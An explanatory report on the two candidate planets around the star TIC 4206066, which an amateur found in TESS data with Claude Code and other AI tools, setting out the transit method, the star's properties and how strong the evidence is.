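# The star TIC 4206066 and its two candidate planets

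## What was found, and how a dimming star can reveal a planet

TIC 4206066 is a star about 116 light-years from Earth, a little smaller than the Sun, that may have two previously unknown planets. In September 2026 Pavlo Rabtsevych (spelled Pavel Rabtsevich by some outlets), a product manager living in Spain with no training in astronomy, searched public data from a NASA space telescope using Claude Code and other AI tools. He found that the star dims very slightly every 3.18 days, and that a second, less convincing series of dips repeats every 11.13 days. A planet that passes in front of the star once per orbit would cause regular dips like these, but so would several other things. The inner candidate is the possible planet behind the 3.18-day dips, and the outer candidate is the one behind the 11.13-day dips. Both were still candidates when *Did Claude Help an Amateur Astronomer Discover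 a New Planet?* (Wright, 2026) reported the finding on 9 October 2026, and PCWPlus.hu's *A Claude Code segítségével felfedezhettek egy új bolygót*, a Hungarian report of 13 October, still described the discovery as unofficial.

Claude Code is an AI agent from Anthropic. The user describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent writes the code, runs it and revises it based on the output. Scientists in other fields use such agents too. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* covers eight case studies, mostly from biology, in which much of the work moved from writing code to verifying the results, which was already most of the work in planet hunting.

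### The transit method

At 116 light-years a small planet is far too faint, and far too close to its star, for a telescope like TESS to pick out. Astronomers infer it from the star. If the planet's orbit carries it across the face of the star as seen from Earth, it blocks a little of the starlight for a few hours. This crossing is a transit. The fraction of light lost, the transit depth, is close to the fraction of the star's disc that the planet covers:

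depth ≈ (radius of planet ÷ radius of star)²

The Sun is about 109 times as wide as Earth, so a distant observer watching Earth cross the Sun would see the Sun dim by roughly 84 parts per million (ppm). Jupiter would block about 1 per cent of the light, or 10,000 ppm. The depth of the dip also depends on the size of the star. *A Sub-Earth-Sized TESS Planet Candidate* (Tripp 2026) reports a dip of 365 ppm from a possible planet only 0.7 times as wide as Earth. The dip is this deep because the likely host is a red dwarf roughly a third as wide as the Sun. The same planet would block about 40 ppm of the Sun's light. The depth gives only the ratio of the planet's radius to the star's, so any error in the star's radius causes a proportional error in the planet's.

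Astronomers look for transits in a light curve, a record of a star's brightness over time. A transit appears as a shallow dip. The brightness falls as the planet moves onto the star's disc, stays low while the planet crosses, and recovers as it moves off. The time between dips is the planet's orbital period, or year. The inner candidate's dips last about two hours, according to PCWPlus.hu, and recur every 76 hours. A single dip is not enough to determine the period. Roth and Hartman (2026), who ran a large machine-learning search for transits, did not attempt to work out orbits for the 411 events they saw only once.

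A small planet's transit is often lost in the noise, but astronomers can detect it by combining repeated transits. If the period is 3.18 days, they can cut the light curve into 3.18-day pieces and overlay them. The transits then line up, while random noise averages out. Averaging sixteen transits reduces the noise to about a quarter of its level in a single transit. Nobody knows the period in advance, so a program tries thousands of periods and fits a box-shaped dip to the overlaid pieces for each one. *Automatic search for transiting planets in TESS-SPOC FFIs with RAVEN* (Lafarga, Armstrong and colleagues, 2026) used this method, called box least squares, for periods between half a day and 16 days.

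With this method, a real signal also produces peaks at multiples and simple fractions of its true period. RAVEN, the software of Lafarga and colleagues, tries to remove these peaks so that they do not hide the weaker transits of a second planet. At TIC 4206066, the longer period is 3.5 times the shorter, to within the rounding of the published figures, so every second dip in the outer series keeps a nearly fixed spacing from a dip in the inner one. This could be chance, but it is a reason to check that the second series contains no leftover signal from the first.

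Most planets never transit their stars as seen from Earth. An orbit can lie at any angle to our line of sight, and the planet crosses the star's disc only if we see the orbit nearly edge-on. For a randomly oriented circular orbit, the chance of a transit is roughly the star's radius divided by the orbit's radius. Around a star like the Sun, a planet with a 3.18-day orbit would lie at about 4 per cent of the distance between Earth and the Sun. Its chance of transiting would be about one in nine, because our line of sight would have to be within about 6 degrees of the orbital plane. The chance drops to about one in 21 for an 11.13-day orbit, and to about one in 200 for a planet at Earth's distance. Close-in planets are therefore heavily over-represented among transit discoveries. Because the planets of one system tend to orbit in roughly the same plane, a star with one transiting planet is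 a better than average place to look for another.

A transit does not directly measure a planet's mass. A brown dwarf (a dim, failed star) can be about as wide as Jupiter but many times heavier, and the two would cause much the same dip in a star's light. This is one reason a light curve alone rarely confirms that an object is a planet.

### TESS and its data

The data came from the Transiting Exoplanet Survey Satellite (TESS), which NASA launched in 2018. MIT leads and operates the mission, and NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center manages it. The satellite's four cameras together cover a strip of sky 24 degrees wide and 96 degrees long. TESS observes one strip, called a sector, for about 27 days and then turns to the next. It has covered nearly the whole sky, much of it repeatedly. The "TIC" in the star's name stands for the TESS Input Catalog, the mission's list of stars, and the number is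 the star's entry in that catalog.

The length of a sector limits what a search can find. In 27 days, a planet with a 3.18-day period transits eight or nine times, minus any transits that fall into gaps in the data. One with an 11.13-day period transits only two or three times. Lafarga and colleagues searched only for periods up to 16 days because longer ones would need several sectors. Observing a star again helps a good deal, and TESS had observed TIC 4206066 in 2018 and 2020, before it took the data in which Rabtsevych first noticed the dips.

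TESS supplies its measurements in two main forms. Full-frame images show everything in the cameras' view, so anyone can extract a light curve for any sufficiently bright star in them. TESS saved these images every 30 minutes in its first 26 sectors, every 10 minutes in sectors 27 to 55, and every 200 seconds since then. For a chosen list of stars, it also saves small cut-outs more often, every two minutes. A two-hour transit then contains about 60 measurements, compared with four in the earliest full-frame images, which makes the steepness of its edges much easier to measure. TESS was due to collect two-minute data on TIC 4206066 between 31 October and 26 November 2026.

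Because the view is so wide, the pixels are coarse. Each one covers about 21 arcseconds of sky on a side, so the full Moon would span fewer than 90 of them. At the distance of TIC 4206066, a pixel is about 750 times as wide as the distance between Earth and the Sun, so several stars can easily share one. Their combined light makes a real transit look shallower than it is, which the mission's standard processing corrects for, and a dip in a faint neighbour can be mistaken for a dip in the target. Tripp's candidate illustrates the second problem. Its two possible host stars lie 17.6 arcseconds apart, less than the width of a pixel, and the same observed dip could be a loss of 365 ppm from the brighter star or 1,089 ppm from the fainter one. After separating the two stars' light, Tripp favours the brighter star as the host, though some of the 2026 data point to the fainter one.

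All of this is public. The Mikulski Archive for Space Telescopes holds the images and ready-made light curves, from which the mission's software has already removed slow drifts. Amateurs were finding candidates in this data well before AI agents could write code for them. Lafarga and colleagues mention Planet Hunters TESS, a project whose volunteers helped find 90 new candidates. Tripp is also an independent researcher.

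### From a dip to a planet

Software first flags a periodic dip when its signal crosses a set threshold. The signal is then vetted for the more common false positives, such as pairs of stars that eclipse each other, natural changes in a star's brightness and instrument faults. If it passes these checks, it becomes a candidate. The TESS team publishes its promising candidates as TESS Objects of Interest, and a parallel list covers candidates from the wider community. MIT describes such a listing as the first step, followed by further work by astronomers around the world.

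Even vetted candidates may not be planets. Lafarga and colleagues cite a catalogue of 772 TESS candidates from the DTARPS project, whose makers estimated that about half were false positives, meaning real dips in brightness caused by something other than a planet. The share varies a lot with the kind of star and how carefully the candidates were vetted, so it doesn't give the odds for TIC 4206066.

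The most reliable way to confirm that a candidate is a planet is to measure its mass. An orbiting planet pulls its star back and forth, and a spectrograph can detect this motion as a small, regular change in the star's radial velocity, its speed towards or away from us. Astronomers can work out the companion's mass from the size of the change. If the companion is really another star, the change is far larger and usually easy to spot quickly. Roth and Hartman used this method on one star among their candidates, TIC 183374187, and confirmed a hot Jupiter, a giant planet very close to its star. Their search had produced 10,091 new candidates.

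Other ground-based observations can narrow down the cause of the dimming without measuring a mass. Sharp images can reveal a second star close to the target. A transit that is deeper in one colour than in another suggests that the light comes from more than one star. MIT's *Space telescope delivers the goods* lists gravitational measurements, high-resolution imaging and closer study of the star itself as the usual steps in confirming a planet.

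When a candidate's mass has not been measured, astronomers can use statistical validation. They calculate how probable a planet is compared with each alternative explanation, given the shape of the dip, the properties of the star, its neighbours in the sky and how common planets and binary stars are. The usual threshold is a probability of at least 99 per cent. RAVEN does this with machine-learning models trained on simulated planets and false positives. It compares the planet with each alternative separately and keeps the lowest resulting probability, which comes from the strongest alternative. Lafarga and colleagues newly validated 118 planets from more than 2.2 million stars. Over 2,000 other candidates looked likely but fell short of validation.

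The dips Tripp reports recur across eight sectors between 2019 and 2026, and those in the 2026 data arrived at the times predicted from the earlier data. This is good evidence that the dips are not noise, but much weaker evidence of what is passing in front of which star. The calculated probability of a false positive is 26 per cent, because the planet might belong to the companion star, and Tripp states that the candidate is not validated.

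A backlog of candidates also slows confirmation. Kevin Hardegree-Ullman of the NASA Exoplanet Science Institute told Wright that there are "just so many candidates", that telescopes are limited and in demand, and that some stars are too faint for follow-up with current instruments. Hardegree-Ullman thinks AI tools will keep helping people search for planets and run basic checks, but won't necessarily help confirm them.

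### Counting candidates and planets

The NASA Exoplanet Archive, the standard register, listed 8,148 TESS project candidates on 8 September 2026. Three days later it listed 6,366 confirmed planets, 936 of them from TESS. The TESS count passed 1,000 soon afterwards, in a week that added 70 new planets and raised the overall total to 6,445, according to *(More Than) One Thousand TESS Planets!* from IPAC, the Caltech centre that hosts the archive. By 9 October, Wright was giving the TESS count as more than 1,000.

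The candidate table includes planets known before TESS and false positives, according to NASA Exoplanet Archive's *TESS Project Candidates*, so 8,148 overstates the number of open cases on the official list. The table also leaves out many candidates published by other teams. Roth and Hartman's new candidates alone outnumber all its entries. The confirmed count includes validated planets with no measured mass. For example, NASA Exoplanet Archive's *TIC 206466666 Overview* lists a planet validated by Lafarga and colleagues as a "Confirmed Planet".

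News reports further blur the line between candidates and confirmed planets. Wright is careful about TIC 4206066 but credits a NASA model with identifying around 7,000 exoplanets, when the model had picked out candidates from TESS data. NASA's sky map, in *TESS Planet Hunter Reveals a Map of the Dazzling Night Sky* (2026), has nearly 6,000 dots for confirmed planets and candidates together. Some coverage of Rabtsevych's finding makes the same mistake. On 11 October, Coirault's *Grâce à Claude Code, cet internaute affirme avoir trouvé « une planète »* (2026), on the French site Journal du Geek, described a candidate. Three days later, the same site published Carballeda's *Depuis son bureau avec l'aide de l'IA, ce chercheur indépendant* (2026) under a headline that credited the researcher with discovering a new planet. TESS was not due to observe the star again until 31 October.

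## What is known about the star

Published accounts of the finding contain little about TIC 4206066 itself beyond Wright's distance of roughly 116 light-years and the description "a little smaller than our own Sun". They give no figure for its radius, mass, temperature or brightness, and no spectral type, sky position or other catalogue name. They also don't mention a companion star or any known variability, which leaves both questions open.

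Such figures usually come from public catalogues. The TESS Input Catalog lists brightness measurements from several surveys and, where the data allow, estimates of a star's temperature, radius and mass. ExoFOP, a website where astronomers share follow-up observations, repeats these values and adds newer ones. Gaia, a European Space Agency satellite that observed nearly two billion stars before it shut down in 2025, supplies positions and distances. SIMBAD, a database run from Strasbourg, lists a star's names and the papers that mention it. Tripp checked ExoFOP, SIMBAD and several planet catalogues for the two stars of GJ 774 and found no earlier report of a planet around either.

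TIC 206466666, which has a planet validated by Lafarga and colleagues, is a different star from TIC 4206066 despite the similar number. The NASA Exoplanet Archive lists its radius as 0.67 times the Sun's, its temperature as 4,620 kelvin and its distance as about 417 light-years. This report uses it for comparison below.

### Distance

As Earth moves around the Sun, a nearby star seems to shift slightly against the more distant ones. Half of the full shift is the star's parallax, and the distance follows from it directly:

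distance in parsecs = 1 ÷ parallax in arcseconds

The star is 116 light-years (35.6 parsecs) away, so its parallax must be about 28 milliarcseconds, the apparent width of a two-centimetre coin almost 150 kilometres away. Any parallax between 28.0 and 28.2 milliarcseconds would give the same distance to the nearest light-year.

Gaia measures angles this small precisely. For TIC 206466666, the archive lists a parallax of 7.794 milliarcseconds with an error of 0.021, or about 0.3 per cent. The same error on a parallax of 28 milliarcseconds would be less than 0.1 per cent, or about a tenth of a light-year in distance.

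The listed distances differ slightly from the inverse of the listed parallaxes. Inverting the parallax of TIC 206466666 gives 128.3 parsecs, but the NASA Exoplanet Archive lists 127.8. For TOI-4406, the same calculation gives 263.8 parsecs, but the archive's *TOI-4406 Overview* lists 261.8. Both listed distances correspond to parallaxes 0.029 milliarcseconds larger, which matches a known offset in the parallaxes that Gaia released in 2018. For a parallax of 28 milliarcseconds, this correction changes the distance by only 0.1 per cent.

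The distance is probably the best-known property of TIC 4206066, assuming Wright's figure comes from Gaia. The main potential source of error is an unseen companion, whose pull would make the star wobble and could distort the parallax. Gaia publishes a score for how well the motion of a single star fits its measurements. The score is close to 1 for most single stars, and a value above about 1.4 often means a second star is present.

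### Radius, temperature and mass

The Sun would appear only 0.26 milliarcseconds wide at this distance, far too small for an ordinary telescope to resolve. Astronomers usually calculate a star's radius instead. The brightness we receive falls with the square of the distance, so brightness and distance together give the luminosity, the total light the star emits. The temperature determines how much light each square metre of its surface emits, in proportion to the fourth power. The radius follows from how much surface the star needs to produce its luminosity:

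radius ÷ Sun's radius = √(luminosity ÷ Sun's luminosity) × (Sun's temperature ÷ star's temperature)²

A 1 per cent error in a star's temperature changes its calculated radius by 2 per cent. The same error in the distance changes it by 1 per cent, and in the brightness by half a per cent. Because the distance to TIC 4206066 is well constrained, most of the uncertainty in its radius should come from its temperature.

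TOI-4406 shows how much this can matter. The TESS Input Catalog gives a temperature of about 5,907 kelvin and a radius of 1.41 times the Sun's, with an uncertainty of roughly 5 per cent in the radius. A later study found 6,219 kelvin and 1.29 solar radii. If the luminosity stays the same, the higher temperature alone would reduce the radius to 1.27, accounting for nearly all of the change. The archive lists the star's giant planet at 11.2 Earth radii. With the older stellar radius, the same transits would have given about 12.3.

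Astronomers measure the star's brightness and parallax directly, but they infer its temperature by comparing its colours or spectrum with models of stellar atmospheres. There is very little dust within 116 light-years of the Sun to redden the star and make it look cooler than it is. A good spectrum of TIC 4206066 would probably improve the estimate of its radius more than any other single observation.

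The star's mass is even harder to determine. A single star has no companion whose orbit would reveal its mass, so catalogues estimate it from the temperature, using relations based on binary stars, or from models of how stars evolve. Errors in the mass matter less, however. The size of a planet's orbit depends on the cube root of the star's mass, so a 10 per cent error in the star's mass changes the orbit's size by about 3 per cent, and a planet's mass derived from radial velocities by about 7 per cent.

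Rabtsevych's temperature estimate for the inner candidate may point to a smaller and dimmer star than Wright's description suggests. Wright reports the estimate as around 1,000 degrees Fahrenheit, or about 811 kelvin. A planet on a 3.18-day orbit around the Sun would reach about 1,350 kelvin if it absorbed all the light that fell on it and spread the heat evenly. A planet's temperature varies with the fourth root of its star's luminosity, so 811 kelvin implies a star with about 13 per cent of the Sun's luminosity, or 18 per cent if the planet reflected 30 per cent of the light.

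That is close to the luminosity of TIC 206466666, which also works out at 18 per cent of the Sun's. A typical star nine-tenths as wide as the Sun would emit around 60 per cent as much light as the Sun, and a planet on this orbit would have to reflect about four-fifths of the light it received to stay at 811 kelvin. Wright doesn't give the calculation behind the estimate, so it may be rough. "A little smaller" may also mean only about two-thirds as wide as the Sun. The difference in the star's width would change the calculated widths of both candidate planets by the same proportion.

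### Position and TESS observations

Wright links the data that Rabtsevych searched to Sector 98, which narrows down the star's location. Based on the camera directions in MIT's *Observation Sector 98*, the sector is a strip of sky entirely south of the ecliptic, the plane of Earth's orbit. It runs from Orion through Lepus and Columba to the area around the south ecliptic pole in Dorado.

The dates of the next observation are weaker evidence of the star's position. TESS points away from the Sun, so the centre of its strip moves east by about one degree a day. The middle of the November 2026 observation falls 24 days earlier in the year than the middle of Sector 98. If TESS keeps to the same pattern, the two strips are centred about 24 degrees apart, which is also the width of a strip, so they barely touch near the ecliptic but overlap increasingly towards the pole. The star is therefore probably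 either near the western edge of Sector 98's strip or well to the south.

Sector 98 was about twice as long as a normal sector because it covered four of the satellite's orbits around Earth, while most sectors cover two. NASA's *Sector 98* lists 55.94 days of data and 1.46 days of pauses between 9 November 2025 and 5 January 2026. NASA's rules require a sector's data to be in the public archive within two months, so these measurements should have been available by early March, half a year before Rabtsevych's search.

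The accounts don't give sector numbers for 2018 and 2020, but they can be narrowed down from the dates. NASA dates the start of regular observations to 25 July 2018, so only Sectors 1 to 6 began that year. TESS spent the first half of 2020 on the northern sky and returned to the south in July with Sector 27, so the 2020 data must come from Sectors 27 to 33. TESS returns to a given strip of sky at about the same time of year, which makes Sector 5 or 6 most likely for 2018 and one of Sectors 31 to 33 most likely for 2020. A star close to the ecliptic pole would be an exception, since TESS can observe that region in many sectors of the same year.

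| Data | Sector | Time between full-frame images | Images during a two-hour dip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Between 1 and 6, most likely 5 or 6 | 30 minutes | 4 |
| 2020 | Between 27 and 33, most likely 31 to 33 | 10 minutes | 12 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 98 | 200 seconds | 36 |

TESS may also have recorded the star every two minutes in one or more of these sectors, though the accounts don't mention it. The search probably relied on full-frame images. Rabtsevych told Wright that it covered more than 126,000 stars, several times as many as TESS records at two-minute intervals in a sector.

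The amount of data also gives a rough check on the number of dips. Darth Sahara reports in *Claude Code помог найти возможную экзопланету в архиве NASA* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, that Rabtsevych found 23 dips in the three data sets. With a period of 3.18 days, Sector 98 should contain 17 or 18 transits of the inner candidate. If TESS observed the star for one normal sector in each of the earlier years, those sectors would add about eight transits each, for a total of around 33.

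The planned pauses explain little of the shortfall. NASA's orbit summary divides Sector 98 into stretches of about a week, separated by five-hour gaps. A gap that long can hide a whole two-hour transit, but on average the gaps in the sector would together affect fewer than one transit. Stray light from Earth or the Moon may have spoiled more of the data, or Rabtsevych may have counted only the clearest dips or used only part of Sector 98.

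### What the distance and brightness mean for later study

Even without a catalogue value, we can use the star's distance to estimate roughly how bright it looks. Astronomers measure this in magnitudes, where a lower number means a brighter star and a difference of five means a factor of 100. The Sun would have a magnitude of about 7.6 from 116 light-years away, a little too faint for the naked eye but easy to see with binoculars. At the same distance, a star nine-tenths as wide as the Sun would be slightly fainter than magnitude 8. One like TIC 206466666 would be close to magnitude 10, and we would receive only about a fifth as much light from it as from the nine-tenths-width star.

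Either would be bright enough for detailed work with large telescopes. To measure a star's radial velocity, a spectrograph spreads its light into thousands of narrow bands of colour, so a bright star allows shorter exposures or more precise results. At the distance of TIC 206466666, TIC 4206066 would look about 13 times fainter. Hardegree-Ullman's warning that some candidates are too faint for follow-up probably doesn't apply here, although a small planet's pull may still be too weak to measure.

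The star's closeness to Earth also makes it easier to search for companions. At 35.6 parsecs, one arcsecond on the sky corresponds to 35.6 times the distance between Earth and the Sun. A telescope that can separate objects a tenth of an arcsecond apart could therefore detect a sufficiently bright companion at 3.6 times the Earth-Sun distance from the star, which is closer than Jupiter is to the Sun.

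Nearby stars also tend to move faster across the sky. The archive lists the motion of TIC 206466666 as 88 milliarcseconds a year. A star with the same sideways speed at 116 light-years would move about 0.32 arcseconds a year. In 70 years it would move 22 arcseconds, roughly the width of a TESS pixel, and old photographs could then show whether another star lies behind its present position. Tripp used archival plates this way for GJ 774, but the accounts don't include a figure for the motion of TIC 4206066.

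The star is less favourable in one respect, because a planet's transits are shallower than they would be at a smaller star. Tripp describes small planets that transit the nearest red dwarfs as the easiest terrestrial planets to study in detail, because the stars are bright and the transits are deep for the planet's size. GJ 774 is less than 42 light-years away, and a planet crossing its brighter star would block a fraction of the light four to seven times as large as the same planet would at TIC 4206066. The factor is about four if TIC 4206066 is closer to two-thirds of the Sun's width and about seven if it is closer to nine-tenths.

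## From 126,000 stars to two repeating dips

Pavel Rabtsevich (the spelling he uses on X) began with one batch of TESS data, the double-length Sector 98, which by his count contained measurements of more than 126,000 stars. He had no telescope, but he subscribed to several AI tools. Wright names Claude Code, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and Jev, from a company called TypeSafe. Rabtsevich gave the data to all three and asked them to look for patterns of dimming that a planet could cause. He says that searching the whole data set and testing the one star he picked took about two weeks.

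### Narrowing the list

A first pass through 126,000 stars turns up many dips, and planets cause few of them. Rabtsevich told Wright that he pushed the models "round after round" to improve their methods, checked their output against other models, and kept shortening the list of signals. The published accounts don't give the number left at each stage or his reasons for dropping the others.

Two other searches suggest that 126,000 stars would produce roughly 250 to 1,450 signals. The range is rough because the searches used different thresholds and different kinds of stars. 凤凰网科技's *业余天文爱好者用AI“挖星* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Kevin Bond, an OpenAI engineer and amateur astronomer, searched about 100,000 stars observed by Kepler, NASA's earlier planet-hunting telescope. His program flagged more than 200 signals, and he singled out two stars. Wanderers' *volunteer AI agents searching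 the sky* reports that a volunteer project's pilot search of 1,998 TESS stars found 23 strong repeating signals. The project ruled out all of them, including 17 that were pulsating stars.

Ten of Bond's signals came from planets that astronomers had already confirmed, which he took as evidence that the program could find what he was looking for. The same check would work for Sector 98. If a search misses most of the known planets in its own data, or finds them only alongside thousands of spurious signals, its other results deserve less trust. The accounts of Rabtsevich's search don't mention such a check.

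He eventually settled on TIC 4206066, which dimmed very slightly every 3.18 days. He then checked the star's measurements from 2020 and 2018 and found dips at the same interval in both. The same work also produced the 11.13-day series, but Wright mentions the older data only in connection with the 3.18-day dips.

### Box least squares

The standard algorithm for such a search is box least squares, which Géza Kovács, Shay Zucker and Tsevi Mazeh introduced in 2002. It rests on the folding method described earlier. For each star, a program goes through four steps:

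1. Remove slow changes in brightness. Starspots rotate in and out of view, and the instrument drifts. The program estimates the slow trend, for instance from the median brightness in a moving window about a day long, and divides the light curve by it. If the window is too short, this step removes part of the transit as well.
2. Choose a trial period and fold the light curve, so that each measurement is placed by how far through the cycle it falls.
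3. Slide a box-shaped dip along the folded curve, trying different positions and widths. For each one, the best-fitting depth is the average brightness outside the box minus the average inside it.
4. Record the strongest dip for that period, move to the next period, and finally rank all the results by signal-to-noise ratio.

The box shape matters because a transit is brief. A two-hour dip in a 76-hour cycle leaves the star at its normal brightness for more than 97 per cent of the time. Older methods look for smooth waves, which fit this pattern badly but suit a pulsating star, whose brightness changes all the time.

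If the noise in each measurement is independent of the rest, the signal-to-noise ratio is roughly

signal-to-noise ≈ (depth ÷ error of one measurement) × √(number of measurements inside the dips)

Suppose a dip is 200 ppm deep and one 200-second image measures the star's brightness to within 300 ppm. A two-hour dip spans 36 images, so its signal-to-noise ratio is 4. Across 126,000 stars, noise alone would produce thousands of single dips that strong. At a period of 3.18 days, Sector 98 should contain about 17 dips, with a combined ratio of 16. At 11.13 days it would contain only five, with a combined ratio of 9, so equally deep dips are weaker evidence when the period is longer.

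For comparison, the main TESS pipeline normally flags signals above 7.1 on a similar scale, and Tripp's candidate reached 7.95. In *Statistical Validation and Vetting of Exoplanet Candidate TOI 7475.01*, Escolà-Rodrigo (2026) used box least squares on a signal with a period of 3.2538 days, close to that of the inner candidate. Those dips are about 4,600 ppm deep, and the ratio is 294. The accounts of TIC 4206066 include no such figure for either series of dips.

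The trial periods also have to be close together. Sector 98 spans about 17 cycles of 3.18 days. If the trial period is two minutes off, the last dip lands more than half an hour out of line with the first, and the folded dip blurs. With the 2018 data included, the span grows to about 800 cycles, and the same two minutes add up to more than a day. To keep the dips as well aligned, the trial periods would have to be only two or three seconds apart, which means testing nearly 50 times as many. It makes sense to search one sector first and add older data only for the promising stars, as Rabtsevich did.

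None of the accounts names box least squares as the algorithm he or his AI tools used, but it is the most likely choice. Astropy and Lightkurve, two Python packages that astronomers use widely, include free versions, and a coding agent asked to look for transits would probably use one of them. The tools could also have written their own algorithm or used machine learning, and "improve their own methods" could describe any of these.

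The missing detail makes it hard to judge how thorough the search was, including how many real planets it would have missed. This matters less for TIC 4206066, because the data are public and anyone can run box least squares on the star to see whether a peak appears at 3.18 days. According to 凤凰网科技, an astronomer at the SETI Institute, a research organisation in California, independently reran the search behind Bond's results and found the same two signals. The October accounts mention no independent rerun for TIC 4206066.

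### Who did what

News reports differ on who deserves the credit. Coirault's headline gives much of it to Claude Code, while Carballeda's gives it mainly to the researcher. PCWPlus.hu goes furthest, writing that if the November measurements support the theory, the find can count as another discovery by Claude, alongside a previously unknown enzyme system. Rabtsevich opened his 7 October thread on X with "I think I found a planet nobody knew existed."

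He told Wright that he planned the search, chose the tests, judged whether each result was strong enough and decided what to keep, while the AI tools worked out the methods and wrote and ran the analysis. He said he couldn't have processed so much data without them. A couple of years earlier, his job had meant building a lot of spreadsheets.

Rabtsevich used three tools, and nobody has said which of them first picked out TIC 4206066, so the accounts don't support saying "Claude found it." The only work they link specifically to Claude Code is the testing, which came after Rabtsevich had chosen the star. He also decided to look for planets, kept going when the early answers were poor, and asked MIT to have TESS observe the star again.

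Rabtsevich had no training in astronomy, so much of the specialist knowledge probably came from the models, including what a transit looks like and which tests astronomers normally run. Treating the tools as a fast calculator would therefore be just as misleading. He may have chosen his tests from a list that a model suggested, and he may have relied on a model's explanation of a result to judge whether it was strong enough. He is also the only source for how the work was divided. The prompts and the code would show much more about that than an interview can.

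The other AI-assisted searches were similar. Bond had Codex compare several published search methods and combine them into one program, which he tested and revised repeatedly. One agent in the program scanned the light curves for suspicious signals, and a second examined them more closely. Ethan Byrd, the founder of an email infrastructure start-up, tried several models before choosing OpenAI's Astra. He had it review the published methods and write the search software. Their first pass through about 19 million stars produced 49 candidates.

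In each case the AI built on methods astronomers had already published. Hardegree-Ullman expects people to keep using AI tools to "string together publicly available code". Plenty of such code exists, including NASA's ExoMiner++, a model that predicts which possible transits are due to planets and is free to download.

Rabtsevich's habit of checking one model against another probably helped, though it's hard to say how much. Wanderers reports a test in which AI agents judged 100 TESS signals whose true nature was already known, with the scoring rules fixed and the answers sealed beforehand. Three models working alone were right 83 to 86 per cent of the time, below the project's required accuracy. A conventional program scored 80 per cent. When two models judged each signal and a stronger one settled their disagreements, accuracy rose to 93 per cent. With only 100 signals, each figure is uncertain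 by 5 to 8 percentage points, and Wanderers says the 93 per cent still needs confirming on a fresh sample. Models can also make the same mistake, especially if they all start from the same badly cleaned light curve.

### The 74 tests

After identifying the star, Rabtsevich ran 74 tests with Claude Code to try to disprove his hypothesis. The accounts describe only one in any detail. He gave the agent two of the three data sets and asked it to predict when the star would dim in the third. He did this for all three combinations, and Wright reports that the predictions were correct each time. Darth Sahara adds that Rabtsevich had hidden the relevant stretches of data from the model.

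The figure of 74 tests is hard to interpret without a list of the tests and their results. Many could be the same search run with slightly different settings, in which case a signal that passed one would usually pass the others. It's unclear how many the signal passed. If the tests were independent and each had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a real planet, a real planet would fail three or four of the 74 on average and pass them all only about 2 per cent of the time. A few failures would therefore not be worrying, and passing every test would suggest that the tests were too easy to pass or overlapped a lot.

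Tripp's paper on GJ 774 is easier to assess because it lists its main tests and what each one rules out. For example, comparing odd- and even-numbered dips can reveal a pair of eclipsing stars. Rabtsevich may well have made the same comparison, but none of the accounts mentions it.

### How a small error in the period grows

Predicting a transit takes only two numbers, a reference time and a period. Together they are called an ephemeris. The program adds the period to the reference time once for each orbit, so any error in the period also gets added once per orbit. After n orbits,

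error in predicted time ≈ √((error in reference time)² + (n × error in period)²)

Nobody can repeat Rabtsevich's prediction from the published period alone, because "3.18 days" is rounded. The true period could be up to 0.005 days, or 7.2 minutes, longer or shorter, so after ten orbits the predicted time could be off by up to 72 minutes.

The table shows how far errors of different sizes could grow if TESS observed the star in early December of both 2018 and 2020, the middle of the most likely range. The dates for the next observation come from MIT's *Observation Sector 110*.

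| Error in the period | Sector 98 to November 2026 (107 orbits) | 2020 to Sector 98 (about 570 orbits) | 2018 to Sector 98 (about 800 orbits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 minutes | 12.8 hours | 68 hours | 96 hours |
| 30 seconds | 54 minutes | 4.8 hours | 6.7 hours |
| 1 second | 1.8 minutes | 9.5 minutes | 13 minutes |

An error of 96 hours is longer than the whole 76-hour cycle, so a prediction that uncertain would fit a dip at any time.

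If Rabtsevich could time each of the 17 dips in Sector 98 to within 10 minutes, a straight line through those times would give the period to within about 30 seconds. With only that estimate, he would have had to search a window several hours wide to find the dips in the 2020 data. Combining the 2018 and 2020 observations gives a much more precise period. They are about 230 orbits apart, so an error of a few minutes at each end leaves the period uncertain by only one or two seconds. From those two years alone, he could have predicted the dips in Sector 98 to within about 15 minutes.

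Astronomers routinely reach this precision. Alton (2025), in *TOI-4070 .01 (Exoplanet, Candidate)*, lists a period of 3.1504798 days for a different candidate, with an error of 0.0000074 days, or about 0.6 seconds. After 400 orbits, or nearly three and a half years, that error grows to just over four minutes. The reference time has its own error of about two minutes, and the formula gives a combined error of a little under five minutes.

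The formula assumes a constant period. Two planets orbiting the same star pull on each other, which can make their transits come early or late. The shift is often seconds or minutes, but in some systems it is much larger.

### How much the predictions prove

A two-hour dip fills 2.6 per cent of a 3.18-day cycle. If the dips in one data set were unrelated to those in the other two, a predicted time would fall inside a dip about once in 38 attempts. Three independent predictions would all succeed by luck about once in 56,000 attempts.

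The three predictions aren't independent. Each one tests whether a single ephemeris fits all the dips, so if one succeeds, the others probably will too. If the dips in Sector 98 had come an hour later than the 2018 and 2020 data predicted, a prediction of the 2018 times from the other two data sets would have missed by only 24 minutes, and a prediction of the 2020 times by 17. Predicting Sector 98 is the hardest of the three, because it lies five years beyond the other data. The chance of getting all three right by luck is therefore much closer to 1 in 38 than to 1 in 56,000.

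The depth of the dip at the predicted time is better evidence than the timing alone. At the times Tripp had predicted for 2026, the average dip was 304 ppm deep, about seven times the margin of error. Tripp also scrambled the timing of the 2026 data many times, and none of the scrambled versions produced a dip as deep. The accounts of Rabtsevich's test don't include the depth of the predicted dips or how many minutes early or late they came. Both figures should be easy to calculate from the public data, and they could make the case much stronger than 1 in 38.

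Tripp's test has another advantage, because the 2026 data played no part in the choice of star. Rabtsevich had already seen dips in all three data sets when he asked Claude Code to predict them. Hiding some of the data from the agent stopped it from copying the answer, but he would probably never have run his test on a star without dips in every set.

How much this matters depends on when he looked at the older data. If he chose the star from Sector 98 alone before opening the data from 2018 and 2020, that first look was a fair test, arguably better than the later predictions. Wright's account suggests this order. But if he compared a whole shortlist with the older data and kept the star that matched, some of the agreement could be luck. Among 38 spurious signals, about one would match the 2020 data by chance. Among around 1,450, the top of the range estimated earlier for a first pass, about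 one would match both older sets. Fewer would be enough in practice, because the Sector 98 data alone give the times of the older dips only to within several hours. The accounts don't give the number of other stars he checked this way.

The test also depends on how well he hid the data. Claude Code can use the files in its working folder and anything earlier in the same session. If either contained an ephemeris fitted to all three data sets, Claude Code could have predicted the hidden dips without working anything out from the other two sets. Starting a fresh session with only those two sets would avoid this.

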